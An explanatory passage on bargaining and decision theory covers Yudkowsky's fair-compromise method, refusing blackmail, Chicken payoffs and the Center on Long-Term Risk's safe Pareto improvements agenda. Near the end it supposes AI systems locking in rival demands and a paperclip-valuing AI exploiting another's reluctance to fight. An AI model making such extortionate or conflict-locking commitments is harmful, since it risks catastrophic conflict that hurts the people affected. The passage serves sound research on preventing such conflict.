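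If the first agent accepted 11, others would have a reason to claim that they too deserved 13. If both insisted on their own view, they would get 8 each. Yudkowsky suggests that she could accept 10 while he gets 11. He would then get less than the 12 he would have got by accepting her view, so he wouldn't gain by disagreeing. She would get less than the 11 that he considers fair, so he wouldn't be rewarding her for disagreeing either. More generally, an agent can accept a bargain that it considers unfair, as long as the other side also does worse than it would have done under the bargain the agent considers fair.

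To find such a bargain, each side can list outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides, and the agent making the list loses more at each step. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, they should find an outcome both will accept.

In the comments, Armstrong proposes giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves. In this example, the first agent would get 11 and the second 12, so both would do better than under Yudkowsky's compromise. But a commenter points out that each agent's view would then affect only the other's payoff. Even a slightly spiteful agent could claim that the other deserved less without lowering its own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's method, claiming more than one's fair share always reduces the claimant's payoff.

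### When the other side refuses too

These methods depend on the other side responding to refusal. Arbital illustrates the problem by adding to the prisoner's dilemma a nuclear attack that leaves both players with −100. Suppose the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and adopts a policy of defecting if the first player cooperates and attacking otherwise. A first player who follows CDT and foresees this policy will cooperate, so the blackmail succeeds.

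But a smarter first player might have examined how the second chooses its policy and arranged to attack unless that policy is to cooperate whatever he does. The second player compares its possible policies, finds that unconditional cooperation gives the best result, and gives in. Arbital acknowledges that the current formula for logical decision theory fails here. An agent using it resists blackmailers who give up when they foresee a refusal, but not those who have arranged to carry out the threat anyway. Deriving a general rule against giving in to blackmail is still an open problem.

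The earlier calculation treated *u* as a fact about the population of blackmailers, but blackmailers can change it if they can decide to threaten people regardless. If enough of them do, *u* rises above the threshold and refusing is no longer the better policy. A refuser can reply that she refuses to discourage them from becoming blackmailers of this kind, but they can reply that they threaten regardless to discourage her from becoming a refuser. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution to this, even when both sides can simulate each other perfectly.

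DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the same objection to policies of insisting on a fair share. Such a policy prevents conflict if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side takes it as given and chooses its best response. But an agent who insists on fairness doesn't respond that way herself, because it would leave her open to exploitation, and the other side may follow the same reasoning and commit to demanding more than a fair share. He also doubts that all capable agents will reason alike about bargaining, even if they share a decision theory, because their beliefs and their experience of other agents may differ.

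In Arbital's account of the ultimatum game, a proposer who follows CDT and knows that the responder will reject anything below $9 does best to offer her $9. A responder who can credibly refuse low offers can therefore use that ability to protect a fair share or to take almost everything.

Becoming updateless doesn't remove the conflict. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents who both ignore each other's demands are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other. With the earlier payoffs (3 each if both swerve, 4 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 for swerving alone and 0 each in a crash), let *s* be the probability a driver assigns to the other swerving. The expected payoff is 4*s* for going straight and 2 + *s* for swerving, so going straight is better when *s* is above two-thirds. If both drivers are that confident that the other will swerve, they crash. DiGiovanni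 still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

More generally, an agent faces a trade-off between using what she learns about others and denying them influence over her. If she always responds to new information, she can adapt to agents she didn't foresee, but they can steer her by choosing what to commit to. She can prevent this by never responding, but then she has to rely on the beliefs she held when she chose her policy, which in a complicated world will have left out many of the agents she later meets.

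She might look for something in between. Suppose a driver in Chicken learns that her opponent has committed himself to going straight, when he could have agreed to toss a coin for who swerves. The coin toss would have given each of them an average of 3. If she goes straight with probability *r*, he averages 4(1 − *r*), which is less than 3 when *r* is above one-quarter. So she can swerve almost three-quarters of the time and still leave him worse off than the coin toss would have. This reduces her own average from 2, which she would get by always swerving, to about 1.5.

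That deters an opponent who foresees her response and cares about it, but he might commit to punishing anyone who responds this way. She can work out how to respond to that too, but her reasoning has to stop somewhere. Agents who expect each other to be reasonable may still do well in practice, but no policy gives the full benefits of both using and ignoring information, whatever the other agents are like.

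### Making conflict less costly

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to reduce the damage when their demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they were going to use. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. DiGiovanni argues that such changes can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness.

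The Effective Altruism Forum version of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* credits the idea of safe Pareto improvements to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. As an example of the danger, the agenda describes a commitment race in which two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of the same resource.

A padded barrier in a game of Chicken shows how an improvement could work. Suppose the padding raises each driver's payoff in a crash from 0 to 1. If both keep the same demands and drive as they would have without the padding, they do better when they crash and the same otherwise.

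But the padding gives the drivers a reason to drive differently. Going straight is now worth 4*s* + (1 − *s*), so it is better than swerving when *s* is above one-half, whereas before *s* had to be above two-thirds. A driver who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will swerve would have swerved before, but now goes straight. If the other driver also goes straight, he gets 1 instead of the 4 he would have got if the first driver had swerved. For the change to be safe, both drivers have to choose as if a crash were still worth nothing.

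DiGiovanni's 2023 essay raises this problem for Yudkowsky's lists of increasingly poor compromises. Suppose an AI system that wants only paperclips is bargaining with one that cares about human interests. The paperclip system is confident that the other will back down from a destructive conflict. It declines a procedure that would make conflict less destructive, because the other system might then demand more.

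The other system could promise to demand no more if the paperclip system takes part than if it declines. But the paperclip system would have to verify what the other system would have demanded if it had declined, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

The agenda also warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements or weaken others' reasons to accept them. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to develop evaluations and datasets to address these risks. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that, at a workshop in February, it discussed how AI companies could make such improvements more likely. External participants stressed the need for more conceptual work and for testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour.
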